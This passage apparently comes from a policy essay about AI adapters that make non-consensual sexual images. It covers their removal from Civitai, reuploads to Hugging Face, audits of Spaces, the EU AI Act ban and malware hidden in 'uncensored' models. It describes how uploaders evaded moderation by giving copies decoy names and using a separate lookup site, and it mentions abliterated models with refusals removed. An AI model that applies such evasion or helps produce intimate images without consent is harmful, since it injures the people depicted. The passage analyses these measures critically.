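Payment firms are not accountable to the people in the images or to the publishers, and they have applied their standards unevenly. In 2023 Stripe was handling payments for sites that produced sexual images of people without consent, while refusing to serve sex workers, according to 404 Media's *Stripe Forbids Sex Work, But Profits From Non-Consensual Porn*. Payment firms also have less power over Hugging Face, where pornography is not the main source of income.

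### Copies and victims on Hugging Face

Civitai gave publishers a short time to retrieve their models before it deleted them, and users organised on Discord, a chat service, to save them. They moved over 5,000 to Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. That is at most a tenth of the models Civitai deleted, but the count excludes private copies and copies on other sites.

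The uploaders gave the copies names such as "Test model", so a woman searching Hugging Face for her own name would not find them. A separate website let users look up a deleted model and see its original name, sample images and a link to the copy, which gave them the information they needed to choose an adapter even though its Hugging Face page looked empty.

404 Media found the copies using a list of deleted models and their hashes that Wagner and Cetinic had compiled. Hugging Face could have checked its stored files against the same hashes and compared weights to find altered copies.

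Removal after complaints has worked less well. In July 2025 the AI news site Transformer sent Hugging Face links to models for making sexual images of celebrities, and the company removed only some of them, according to Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*. In June 2026 Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official* described more than a dozen LoRAs, all from one user, for making nude images of politicians and other public figures, including sitting members of Congress. The LoRAs broke Hugging Face's rules, and none had an age check. Most of the publishers Transformer had identified a year earlier still had accounts.

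Hugging Face also hosts Spaces, demonstrations that let people use a model in a web browser. *Unmoderated by Design*, a July 2026 audit by the research group AI Forensics, found signs that only 3% of the Spaces it examined moderated their output. Seven of the nine leading image editors would undress an AI-generated woman on request, according to Engadget's *Hugging Face reportedly plagued with AI models generating adult deepfakes*.

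AI Forensics then set up its own Space, which collected requests without producing images, and received 1,081 in a week. About 73% were sexual, and 83% of those were to undress or otherwise sexualise someone, roughly 60% of all requests. One Space in one week may not be typical, but its page did not advertise adult content. Such requests pass through Hugging Face's service, so it could control them far more easily than requests made on home computers.

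US senator Margaret Wood Hassan (2026) wrote to Delangue on 30 July, asking among other things how people could report that someone had used a tool on Hugging Face to make intimate images of them. A good reporting page would help, but many victims never learn which tool made the images, so the platform has to search for such adapters itself.

### The EU ban

Since 2 December 2026, the EU's AI Act has prohibited AI systems that generate realistic intimate or sexual images, video or audio of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. It also prohibits systems that generate child sexual abuse material. The ban covers both supplying and using such systems. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026).

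Besides apps made for undressing people, the ban covers providers of general-purpose image generators that lack reasonable safeguards, according to Paul Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*. Such safeguards include safe prompt design and abuse detection (Kitson, 2026, *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*). They work best when a company runs the model on its own servers, because someone who runs it at home can simply remove a filter.

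The AI Act's exemption for free and open-source systems does not cover prohibited practices, so giving a system away does not exempt a hobbyist from the ban. An adapter may not count as an AI system by itself, however, because it can't generate anything until someone loads it with a base model. It is also uncertain when a hub that only stores the file would be responsible for it. Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026) reports that the Commission is consulting on draft guidelines for the ban until 8 January 2027. The final version may settle some of these questions.

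The Commission's original proposal of November 2025 did not include the ban. The EU's member governments added it to their negotiating position in March 2026, and the European Parliament proposed a similar one, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The digital rights group EDRi complains in its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) that lawmakers rushed the ban and bypassed the Act's own procedure for adding prohibitions. *Perspectives on Article 5 AI Omnibus* (Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann, 2026) calls for safeguards with continuous monitoring but warns against overregulating open-source development.

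As of June 2026, neither the US nor the UK had an explicit ban in force on distributing such tools, though the UK had passed one. Sharing the images was already illegal in both countries. A law against the tools could help because an adapter's publisher is sometimes easier to find than its many users, but only if the authorities can identify the publisher.

### What each measure achieved

The measures differ in how many people they affect and how easily those people can get around them.

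| Measure | Example | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal after complaints | Hugging Face, 2025 | Some of the reported models disappeared | Most publishers kept their accounts |
| Restricted access | Abliterated GLM-5.3, 2026 | Users must accept conditions | A user can accept and then ignore them |
| Payment pressure | Civitai, 2025 | At least 50,000 models deleted | Over 5,000 reappeared on Hugging Face |
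| Law | EU ban, 2026 | Large fines possible | Unclear how it applies to free adapters |

Payment pressure had the largest visible effect because it changed the rules of a whole platform at once. Moving the models elsewhere undid some of this effect, but probably not all. Someone already in the Discord group could still find the models, but a teenager looking for a picture of a classmate would no longer come across thousands of examples on a popular site.

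Restricted access depends on checking who is asking. Hugging Face lets publishers require contact details, but Gorwa and Veale point out that unverified details may amount to "friction theatre". Stricter access controls can also fail after a single leak. Meta first released its LLaMA model only to researchers, but someone soon shared it on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network that no single company controls. A model marketplace called Shoggoth, launched in 2023, used similar technology to prevent moderation.

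Nobody can recall an adapter that people have already saved, so a platform prevents more harm by refusing it at upload than by deleting it after many people have downloaded it. Announcing a ban in advance gives users time to make copies. Civitai users began downloading celebrity models in 2023, as soon as they expected stricter rules.

### Malware for people who want uncensored models

People who want a forbidden model are also easy targets for attackers. All five malicious GGUF models in Düzgün's November scan were advertised as uncensored. The earlier 0.5% limit on malicious adapters was based on the assumption that a good adapter saves the user an hour and a malicious one wastes 200. If ordinary models refuse the task, one that complies might be worth ten hours. The user would then accept a risk of up to 10/210, or about 4.8%, so attackers can add far more malware before users stop downloading.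 Someone who catches a virus while looking for illegal images may also be reluctant to report it.

Driving these models off the main hubs makes the lemons problem worse. Users have little way to tell whether a file called "Test model" from an unknown account is a working adapter or malware. Some will give up, which protects the people they would have harmed, but a security researcher with a legitimate need for an uncensored model faces the same risk of downloading malware.

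A hub should still scan uncensored models for malware, even though this makes them safer to use. An infected computer can expose other people's passwords or help attack other machines, so leaving the malware in place would not protect the public. But the hub doesn't have to help people find these models. It could keep lawful ones available by direct link but exclude them from trending lists and recommendations. It should remove adapters for making sexual images of people without their consent, because a more reliable version only does more harm.
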